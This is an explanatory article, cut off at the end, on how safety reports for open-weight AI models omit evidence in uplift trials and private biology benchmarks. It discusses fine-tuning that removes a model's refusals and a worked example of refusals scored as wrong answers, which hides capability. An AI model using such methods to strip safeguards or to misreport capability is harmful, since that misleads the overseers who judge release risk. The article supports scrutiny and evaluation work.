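# Withheld evidence in dangerous-capability reports for open-weight AI models

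## Why open-weight safety reports leave evidence out

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama 3 (2024), OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025), and Thinking Machines' Inkling and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (both 2026). Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because developers usually withhold the training data and the process that produced the weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

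Some developers publish a safety report, often called a "model card", along with the weights. Part of it covers dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model could give material help with severe harm such as a biological or cyber attack. The report usually concludes that the model could not, but the evidence it gives is usually incomplete. A developer may describe a test without publishing its questions, or describe a result without giving the score. It may also train a more dangerous version of the model and report that version's results without releasing it. How far an outsider can check the conclusion depends on which evidence is missing, and developers have quite different reasons for leaving it out.

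### What changes once the weights are public

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not recall those copies. Halting downloads can still slow the spread of a bad model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But existing copies keep working, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that their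 owners can pass them on to others.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives no lasting protection, because anyone who holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can only make this harder. Attackers don't all need the skill to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how one capable team can strip the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to download.

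If a developer tests an open-weight model as released, with its refusals in place, the result describes a model that a determined attacker would not use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this the key flaw of earlier open-weight reports in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, so they trained deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss before OpenAI released it.

Developers also can't see how people use an open-weight model on their own machines. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that host models for others might agree to some monitoring. Tse and colleagues suggest watching indirect signals, such as the modified copies that people post publicly, but concede that these signals leave most use invisible. A developer may therefore never find out that its safety conclusion was wrong.

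Tests before release matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the company behind a closed model can still add filters, ban accounts or withdraw the product after release. Developers also rely on their own judgment when deciding whether to release a model, with no shared standard, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

Releasing the weights partly compensates for missing evidence, because anyone with the hardware can rerun a public test and check the developer's result. Unless the developer gave them early access, outsiders can do this only after the release, when a bad result changes little. They also often lack what they need to repeat a test, such as the questions, the marking scheme, the comparison data or the threshold at which a result would have counted as dangerous.

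### The threshold claim and the marginal-risk claim

Safety reports for open-weight models tend to make one or both of two claims.

The threshold claim is that the model stays below a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its threshold "High". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful uplift towards creating known biological threats. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools, usually the internet alone. The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial with human participants, such as the one Meta ran for Llama 3, but most published evidence comes from question sets and exercises that the model attempts by itself.

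The marginal-risk claim is that the release adds little to the risk that already exists. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step analysis of marginal risk. The analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, and only then looks for evidence that open models add risk. The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not establish by itself that open models increase the risk. The same burden of proof seems to fall on a developer who argues that the increase is small.

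OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after adversarial fine-tuning (further training to imitate what an attacker could do with the weights). OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests some other open model already scored about as well. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* bases its case for releasing Inkling on marginal risk, stating that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

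A model could exceed a capability threshold but add almost no risk if three similar models are already available. It could also be the most dangerous open model yet and still fall below the threshold.

How much a model adds depends on the baseline. A model that adds little compared with other open models from the same month may add a good deal compared with a search engine, and the baseline rises with every release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach high capability without any clear jump, with each release looking harmless compared with the last, so they recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The threshold claim guards against this drift if the threshold is in the right place. Tse and colleagues argue that it should probably be lower for open weights than for closed models, since a release reaches every sort of attacker at once, without account checks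 or usage monitoring.

To check a threshold claim, a reader needs to know where the threshold is and why it was set there. A marginal-risk claim requires the names and scores of the comparison models, and some account of how hard the testers worked to get good results from each. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to its open rivals, which they acknowledge understates what the rivals can do. If anything, this makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not undermine their conclusion, but a reader can work this out only because they described the set-up.

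### From test to verdict

Between a test and the sentence "this model is safe to release" lie several steps, and a developer can withhold any of them.

| Link | What it consists of | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The questions or exercises that the model attempts | Whether they resemble any step of a real attack |
| Elicitation | The effort to bring out the most the model can do: tools, prompts, further training, repeated attempts | Whether an attacker would get more out of it |
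| Model answers | What the model wrote or did, including refusals | Whether a poor result reflects inability or refusal |
| Grading | The marking rules, and the person or program that applies them | Whether useful answers lost marks |
| Score | The result, with its margin of error | How firm the result is |
| Comparison | Results for other models, for experts, or for people with the internet alone | Whether the score is high or low |
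| Threshold | The score or ability that would count as dangerous | How much room remains below the line |
| Verdict | The conclusion, who reached it and on what grounds | How mixed results led to one answer |

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much leaving out a single baseline can change how dangerous a model looks. The test consists of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a laboratory or from colleagues and which rarely appears in print. OpenAI compares the models' scores with two baselines from human experts. Every model in the comparison beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned. The models would have looked alarming if OpenAI had published only the 63% baseline, and comfortably short of expert level if it had published only the 80% one.

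Wallace and colleagues describe the final determination of risk as a holistic process in which OpenAI weighs test results together with threat models and available safeguards, so neither baseline settles it alone. Because this last step is a judgment, anyone who wants to check it needs OpenAI's reasoning as well as the test results.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions about planning laboratory work and decides beforehand that a score of 60% would be dangerous. The model gets 82 questions right. The developer publishes the score (41%), the threshold and the verdict that the model is well below it. The developer does not report that the model refused 100 of the questions and that the grader counted every refusal as a wrong answer. On the 100 questions it attempted, the model scored 82%. If it would do about as well on the others, an attacker who trained the refusals away would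 have a model that scores far above the threshold. The published numbers are all correct, but nobody outside the company could tell that they don't support the verdict.

The released gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The developers, Wallace and colleagues, report both results and explain the zero.

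In its post on Inkling, Thinking Machines describes its internal test results as "in line with other open-weight models", but it gives no scores and does not name the comparison models. The company reports what kinds of test it ran and what it concluded, but very little of the evidence behind that conclusion.

### Information hazards and other reasons for a gap

The best-known argument for withholding such material comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so a misleading safety claim is a different problem, though it can also do harm.

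Several of Bostrom's subtypes are relevant to capability tests. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a detailed answer key to a biology test might be one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to potent information, even if it is already public, because an attacker with many options saves time by learning which ones work. A list of the stages of an attack at which a model helped most might be an attention hazard even if it contained no new facts.

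Bostrom's category is wide enough to include the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, so a leaked trade secret counts as a hazard to the firm. For reading safety reports, it is more useful to limit "hazard" to information that could help someone carry out an attack, because this keeps commercial secrecy separate from public safety. Bostrom mentions trade secrets, avoiding research bias and setting challenges for study as familiar cases in which people accept ignorance. Two of the ordinary reasons for gaps in safety reports closely resemble these cases.

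Each gap in a report falls into one of four categories, depending on what the developer has said about it.

Some developers leave evidence out because, they say, publishing it could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues, for example, share only high-level details of their fine-tuning procedure, out of concern that describing it in detail could show adversaries how to do it.

**Keeping a test usable.** Language models learn from internet text, so once a test and its answers are online, a later model may have seen them in training. A high score would then reflect memory more than ability. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI describes its tacit-knowledge questions as "uncontaminated" and explains that it made them in-house with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them. The questions follow the stages of making a biological threat, so OpenAI may well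 have also kept them private because they are dangerous, but the benefit it mentions is avoiding contamination.

Developers may leave material out of a report to keep it confidential, because it is covered by a contract, is a trade secret or belongs to a partner. OpenAI gave a small group of outside experts what it calls "non-public details" of its fine-tuning data and methods so that they could review the work. The public knows who saw these details, but the passage that mentions them does not state whether OpenAI withheld them for commercial reasons, for safety or for both.

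**Some reports don't explain why evidence is missing.** The post gives no reason for leaving out the Inkling scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, also draws on "public and private benchmarks" without explaining why some are private.

A test may also be absent altogether. Casper and colleagues went through the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025 and found tests of deliberately altered versions for only one, gpt-oss. They warn that "no mention" does not mean that a developer did nothing: it may have run such tests and not written them up. (Thinking Machines has since reported tests of this kind for Inkling.)

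The term "hazard redaction" fits a gap only when the developer has given danger as the reason. Strictly, a redaction is a deletion that the publisher marks, and many of the gaps in these reports are silent omissions. The label may also lead readers to infer, without evidence, that the hidden result was frightening or that the company was being responsible, when the actual reason might be that a contractor owned the questions or that nobody thought the table worth printing.

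The reason for withholding evidence also affects what an outsider can reasonably ask for. A developer can show hazardous material to vetted reviewers, and it can publish test questions once it has retired the test. It needs the owner's consent to share confidential material. If the developer has given no reason, the obvious request is for one. More than one reason will apply to some material, and could easily apply to a set of biological questions. A stated reason can also be a poor one, since a developer may say that publication would help an attacker when it would not.

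## Human trials of whether a model helps attackers

When Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, it reported two uplift studies, trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. One was about planning chemical and biological attacks, and the other was about breaking into computer systems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes both trials and reports no significant uplift over the internet alone in either. Another Meta paper gives many of the numbers for the cyber trial. For the chemical and biological trial, Meta published a fairly full account of the method but no numerical results.

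### The chemical and biological trial

Meta tested whether Llama 3 could meaningfully improve people's ability to plan a chemical or biological attack. It gave each team of two participants a six-hour scenario in which to write a fictitious plan for acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Meta designed the scenarios to draw out detailed plans that dealt with practical obstacles such as restricted materials, laboratory procedures and the risk of discovery.

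Each team was either low-skill, meaning its members had no formal training, or moderate-skill, meaning they had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations.

Some teams could use only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3. Meta gave the model tools to search the web, read PDFs, run code and consult a preloaded library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. A bare chatbot would probably have helped the teams less, so adding these tools made a reassuring result harder to get. Using the internet alone as the baseline, rather than an older open-weight model, also made it harder.

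Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored the four stages of each plan on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. Meta used a Delphi process to reduce bias and disagreement. In this process, experts typically score separately, see how the others scored, and revise their own scores over several rounds. Meta then combined the stage scores into one overall score.

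Meta reports "no significant uplift" from access to Llama 3. The result was the same when Meta combined all the teams that had a model, when it analyzed the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions separately, and when it separated chemical from biological scenarios. After reviewing the results with its experts, Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from chemical or biological attacks.

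Meta left out almost everything a reader would need to weigh that conclusion:

- the number of teams, in total and in each group
- the scores, overall or by stage
- the size of the difference between the groups, and the interval of uncertainty around it
- the statistical test
- the result of the power analysis, which is a calculation of how large a trial must be to detect an effect of a given size
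- who the graders were, how many there were and how far they agreed

Meta also does not say whether it assigned the teams at random, whether the graders knew which teams had used the model, or whether refusals hindered the teams that used it. Meta recruited teams at two skill levels but mentions subgroup results only by model size and type of weapon, so a reader can't tell whether Llama 3 helped beginners more than people with some training, or whether Meta checked.

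Meta gives no reason for any of these omissions. Danger would be a good reason to withhold the attack plans, and perhaps the scores for each stage, which could be an attention hazard. Meta may have withheld the scenarios so it could reuse the test, and the graders' names because of a contract. But none of these reasons would apply to the number of teams or the size of the overall difference, since an attacker could not learn how to carry out an attack from either.

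Anyone can download Llama 3 and run a new trial, but it would be expensive and would not really check Meta's result. Without Meta's scenarios, paper library and scoring rules, an outsider who got a different result could not tell whether Meta had been wrong or the new trial had measured something else.

### What a null result can rule out

"No significant uplift" means that chance could explain the difference between the groups, not that there was no difference. If a trial is small, or if scores vary a lot from team to team, chance can explain quite a large difference.

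The power of a trial is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. To compare trials that use different scales, statisticians express the effect in standard deviations: they divide the difference between the two group averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. For a trial with n teams in each group, the smallest effect that it has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

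d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84, from requiring 80% power.

Suppose a developer runs a trial with 15 teams in each group. The smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is about 1.0 standard deviation, which would lift the average team with the model above about 84% of the teams without it. With 100 teams in each group, the smallest reliably detectable effect falls to about 0.4 standard deviations, which would lift the average team with the model above about 66% of the teams without it. If the model's true effect were 0.6 standard deviations, it would be a real help to an attacker, but the smaller trial would miss it more often than not.

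Larger trials are expensive, which may be why they are rare. With teams of two, as in Meta's trial, 15 teams per group takes 60 people and 100 per group takes 400, and experts have to grade every plan. Splitting the sample into subgroups makes effects even harder to detect. If the developer in the example looked at chemical scenarios alone, with seven or eight teams per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Several null results from subgroups therefore add little evidence to a null result from the whole sample.

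Power also determines how much a null result should change anyone's mind. In a second invented example, experts estimate before the trial that the model has a 10% chance of giving material uplift. The trial wrongly finds uplift for 5% of harmless models. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models in two versions of the trial.

| Invented example: 1,000 models | Trial with 80% power | Trial with 30% power |
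|---|---|---|
| Models that give material uplift | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, models with a null result | 20 | 70 |
| Harmless models with a null result | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model with a null result gives uplift | 20 of 875, or 2.3% | 70 of 925, or 7.6% |

Finding no significant uplift in the stronger trial should lower the experts' probability that the model helps attackers from 10% to 2.3%, while the same finding in the weaker trial should lower it only to 7.6%. Yet both developers could truthfully publish the same sentence saying that they found no significant uplift.

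Meta says it ran a preliminary study with a "robust power analysis" to make sure its sample was large enough. This is a good sign, and the sample may well have been adequate. But the sample size a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, which Meta does not state. A reader can't tell whether the trial could have detected an effect of 0.4 or only one of 1.0.

Even a careful power analysis can turn out wrong, as it did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in a real laboratory, giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had language models. The researchers planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet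 group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence of tasks. In fact, 5 of 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 of 77 in the model group (5.2%) completed it.

With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling. Hong and colleagues published these figures, so readers can tell that the null result is weak evidence. Meta's trial could have lost power in the same way if its teams also did worse than expected, or if their scores varied more than expected, but nobody outside the company would know.

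Readers could see most of this from an interval. In the laboratory trial, the completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Meta could have published an equivalent interval for Llama 3 in one line.

### The cyber trial, reported twice

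*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Meta's cyber trial in one paragraph, but states the sample size. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its staff, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. They attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found "insignificant uplift" for both groups.

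*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's paper on a set of security tests for language models, gives a fuller account. The researchers divided each hour-long challenge into phases, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges, and recorded how many phases each person completed and how long they took.

With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases on average and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than 2 minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, because results varied so much from person to person. No novice finished either challenge, with or without the model.

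The 22% is hard to interpret because everyone used the model in the second challenge. By then they had an hour's practice, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues point this out, along with problems that would make it look less helpful. Some volunteers were short of time because the second challenge ran into their scheduled meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to leave observers a complete record. So the true effect on novices could be larger or smaller than 22%. The researchers also list as a limitation that "only large effect sizes can be detected".

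Meta's shorter account omits both that admission and the 22%. Anyone who read only that account would probably think the two groups had nearly identical results. There may or may not have been a similar difference in the chemical and biological trial, but Meta has not published a fuller account of that trial in either paper.

In the longer cyber report, Wan and colleagues give no intervals for the differences. They released the automated parts of their test suite, but not the materials for the human trial. They used a version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals for a separate phishing test, but do not mention using such a version with the volunteers. The novices all had technical backgrounds, so they were not beginners with computers.

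### Trials with published numbers

Other researchers have published enough about their trials for outsiders to judge how strong the evidence is. The research institute RAND published an early one in 2024, on planning biological attacks. In 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how well novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer. Later that year came the largest of these trials, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used to try out a set of fixed rules for deciding when a model gives uplift. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

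| Trial | Who ran it | Models | Participants | Main result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | RAND | Models from summer 2023 | 15 teams | No significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64) | Apparently the models' names |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scale AI and SecureBio, with university researchers | Several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 57 novices | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Private questions, which are confidential; operational detail, which could aid misuse |
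| Hong and colleagues | Active Site | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 153 novices | Estimated 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Apparently individual results and chat logs, with no reason given |
| Gupta and colleagues | Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights | One unnamed model before its release | 527 teams | Material uplift for radiological attacks only | The model's name and the scores from a retest, with no reason given |

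Gupta and colleagues summarise RAND's trial, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in their review of earlier work. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.64, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 64% of the time. But the trial was very small. If RAND split the teams evenly, the formula above suggests that it could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Gupta and colleagues call the model GPT-4 in their text but "anonymized LLMs" in their comparison table. If the table is right, RAND published its statistics without naming the models they apply to.

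The two biology trials of 2026 used models of about the same age, but their results look quite different. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with language models did better than those without on seven of eight sets of questions and problems. They also beat experts, who had the internet but no language models, on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

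Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but they label its interval as an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.4 times, from about 5% to over 17%, while the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose about fourfold. The effect is large on either measure, and readers can work out the difference because the researchers published the underlying percentages.

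The exception was a long virology task, on which the novices without models scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to find the right source. They also left a required section out of the instructions for the human participants, so this result is less reliable than the others.

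In the laboratory, the models helped much less. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It gave the estimate of 1.42 and an 86% probability that language models raise the success rate at all. "No significant uplift" and "probably some uplift" are both fair descriptions of this trial. Meta published only a description like the first, without an estimate, so readers can't tell whether the second would also fit its results.

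The two biology trials probably got different results largely because they measured different things. One asked written questions, which a language model can answer directly. The other required beginners to handle cells themselves, and participants in both of its groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Meta's trial falls between the two, because its teams wrote plans but didn't have to carry them out. Its result could therefore overstate or understate how much Llama 3 would help with a real attack, depending on whether the attacker's main difficulty is planning or practical work.

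Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in using language models, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model, and newer tools may help more. The warning applies even more to Meta's 2024 result, since people can now attach much better tools to the same Llama 3 weights.

Both biology trials also bear on whether the danger of publishing can justify Meta's silence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their finding could be an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because it shows that models can substitute for expertise. They decided to publish because hiding the result would make it harder to prepare for the risk. They left out operational detail but reported the effect size and its interval. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing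 Hong and colleagues' paper before authorising it. Two of the trial's funders, including the industry body Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on that board but no authority over the trial's design. The published paper includes completion counts for every task and links to the analysis code.

### The threshold study

Much of the disagreement about uplift arises because there is no agreed threshold between a trivial effect and a material one. Gupta and colleagues tried to set one before collecting data. Their Threshold Exceedance Criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the plans must cover, and how large a difference must be to count as material.

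One group of non-experts planned an attack with internet search only. Another planned with the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch and how much it helps someone improve an existing one. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

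The researchers called an uplift material only if the difference on at least one measure was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The experts also judged the model's instruction to be as good as a specialist's in 19% of the sampled cases in biology, 69% in chemistry, and between those figures in the other two fields. So the model could often explain things at an expert's level without making people's plans materially better by the study's criteria.

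These rules make it hard to find uplift. A model that helped people write new plans but not revise existing ones would not count as giving material uplift, and the researchers also tightened the limit on false positives because they were making many comparisons. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, which includes avoiding capture, but the researchers found no matching improvement in plans written from scratch, so the result did not count as material uplift. However, the comparison for revised plans probably overstates the model's benefit, because people had four extra hours to revise and no group spent that time without the model.

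Outsiders can roughly check the study's power because Gupta and colleagues published the group sizes. In biology, they compared 49 plans written with the model against 90 written without it. The formula above, adapted for unequal groups, gives a smallest detectable effect of about half a standard deviation, and somewhat more after the correction for multiple comparisons. The finding of no material uplift in biology is therefore much stronger evidence than RAND's, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The published group sizes add up to 531, not the 527 that the researchers report. This discrepancy is too small to matter, but outsiders couldn't check Meta's trial for a similar one.

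The researchers report that after the developer found the radiological uplift, it trained the model against the weakness and updated the filter that screens its conversations. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The researchers give no scores or sample size for this retest, so they published almost no evidence that the repaired model was safe, although they had described the original's danger in detail. The repair would also protect less if the model were open-weight, since an attacker could run it without the filter and undo the safety training with further training.

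### Small trials by developers

A trial too small to show that a model is safe can still justify caution. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, Anthropic tested its closed models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 with only 8 to 10 people per condition, and reported uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that the trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Estimates from so few people must be very uncertain, so a result near 1 (little or no uplift) would have been poor grounds for relaxing safeguards, but caution was a reasonable response to a high one.

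The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly small trial comparing Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model, with Moonshot's Kimi K3. About ten people used each model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and the median was zero for both. Reflection concludes that neither model gives material uplift.

Unlike Meta, Reflection published scores, and they show uneven results that its conclusion leaves out. A median of zero means that about half of each group, or more, scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, so some of its members must have scored well above that. With ten people, one or two unusually able participants could easily account for this. It could also mean that Kimi K3 helps a minority of users a good deal, which is what matters if the worry is that a few people will succeed in an attack. Only a larger trial could distinguish these explanations,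 but the published scores at least let readers see that one is needed.

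## Private question sets and expert grading

A set of questions costs far less to run than a human trial. A developer can put several hundred questions to a model in an afternoon, then compare its results with those of rival models on the same questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports five such biology tests. OpenAI published the scores as charts, and Wallace and colleagues described the graders and expert baselines in more detail. Outsiders can see how the models ranked and which baselines they passed, but they mostly can't see the questions, answers or marking.

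### How a question set becomes a score

Experts usually write the questions. A program can easily mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a key. An open-ended test needs a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain. Specialists would need a long time to read every answer, so developers often use an autograder, a language model that marks another model's answers against the rubric. An expert should mark some of the same answers to check the autograder. Other experts take the test, and their scores become the baseline.

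Question format alone can change a score a good deal. A model that knows nothing will average 25% by guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions, but almost zero on open-ended ones. OpenAI rewrote one multiple-choice set as short-answer questions because it considers that version harder and more realistic.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions have a consensus baseline of 80% but an 80th-percentile baseline of only 63%, because a group's most common answers can score higher than most of its members do. If 12 of 30 experts choose the right answer to a four-option question and six choose each of the wrong ones, the consensus answer is right even though 18 experts were wrong.

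Wallace and colleagues also took a consensus of the model's answers, having many copies answer independently and using the most common answer, but the score did not improve. Copies of one model probably share more mistakes than experts from different laboratories do. The 80% baseline is the score of a panel of specialists, so it is only mildly reassuring when a model falls short of it.

A baseline also depends on the conditions under which the experts took the test. OpenAI does not state how long its experts had or whether they could search the web, though it gave gpt-oss a web browser. If they worked quickly and from memory, the baselines are low and the models look more capable than they should, while plenty of time and a search engine would have the opposite effect.

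### The gpt-oss biology tests

OpenAI's staff and partners built or adapted four of the five tests. The table shows how much OpenAI disclosed about each of the four in the model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Questions and marking scheme | Grader | Expert baseline | Reason given for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Private | o1-preview; no agreement rate | About 20%; number of experts not stated | None |
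| Tacit knowledge | Private | None needed (multiple choice) | 80% and 63%; number of experts not stated | Avoiding contamination |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Original multiple-choice set public; OpenAI's version in neither document | GPT-4o; no agreement rate | 54% and 42%, from 19 scientists | None |
| TroubleshootingBench | Private | Not stated | 36.4%, from 12 experts | Avoiding contamination |

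For all four tests, OpenAI left out the models' answers and the individual experts' scores. The paper does include 95% intervals for the models' scores.

**Long-form threat questions.** OpenAI wrote these questions and their rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The autograder was a version of OpenAI's o1-preview from before the company added safety measures. OpenAI checked whether the autograder agreed with "a trusted biosecurity expert", then adjusted the rubric and the autograder in response to the expert's comments. It does not report how often the two agreed or how many answers it checked.

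OpenAI found that every model it tested this way seemed able to put together information on all five stages once its refusals had been trained away or bypassed. The adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert baseline, but the difference between its score and those of the three other open models was within the margin of error.

**Tacit knowledge.** Every model scored between the two expert baselines, but OpenAI's documents differ slightly on which model scored highest. The model card gives the top score to o3, OpenAI's closed model, while Wallace and colleagues put fine-tuned gpt-oss ahead of o3 by one point, which is too small a difference to matter. They explain that they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and that the model card covers the released one, so the numbers are not exactly comparable.

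**ProtocolQA.** OpenAI took 108 questions from a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question introduces a serious error into a common laboratory procedure, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test to set the baseline. Every model scored below their median of 42%.

OpenAI's two documents describe the higher baseline of 54% differently. The model card calls it the consensus score, but Wallace and colleagues call it the accuracy of an expert at the 80th percentile. Those two measures were 17 points apart on the tacit-knowledge questions, so they are not interchangeable. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the models also fell short of the median. Publishing the 19 individual scores would show which description is correct without revealing any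 questions or helping an attacker.

**TroubleshootingBench.** In response to outside reviewers' comments on the draft study, OpenAI added a similar test that models could not have seen. Scientists wrote out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a published paper, they had to change at least several of its steps. They wrote three questions about each procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. The scientists submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after other experts reviewed them.

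According to Wallace and colleagues, the experts and the models answered one question per procedure, or 52 of the 156 questions. A reader of the model card alone would probably assume that the models answered all 156. Every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile of the 12 experts' scores.

With 52 questions, a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 52)), if the questions are treated as a sample of those OpenAI might have asked. A model that scored 30% could plausibly be as good as an expert at the threshold. Replacing one or two of the 12 experts could also have moved the threshold noticeably, because the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score.

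These two troubleshooting tests matter most to OpenAI's verdict on biology. On the other tests, the models did about as well as experts or better by at least one baseline. These include the fifth test, a set of 350 private virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio, on which every model beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI describes gpt-oss as notably strong on written biology questions but not yet at the company's thresholds for complex troubleshooting. It adds that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on visual information. An outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI declined, saying this would leave a major gap.

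OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, but all of its baselines come from experts. A model that solves 30% of troubleshooting questions is worse than a good specialist but could still be far better than a beginner working alone. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, for example, novices with only the internet answered about 5% of difficult biology questions correctly. Without novice baselines for OpenAI's own tests, readers can't tell how far above a beginner the models are.

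### Why the agreement rate matters

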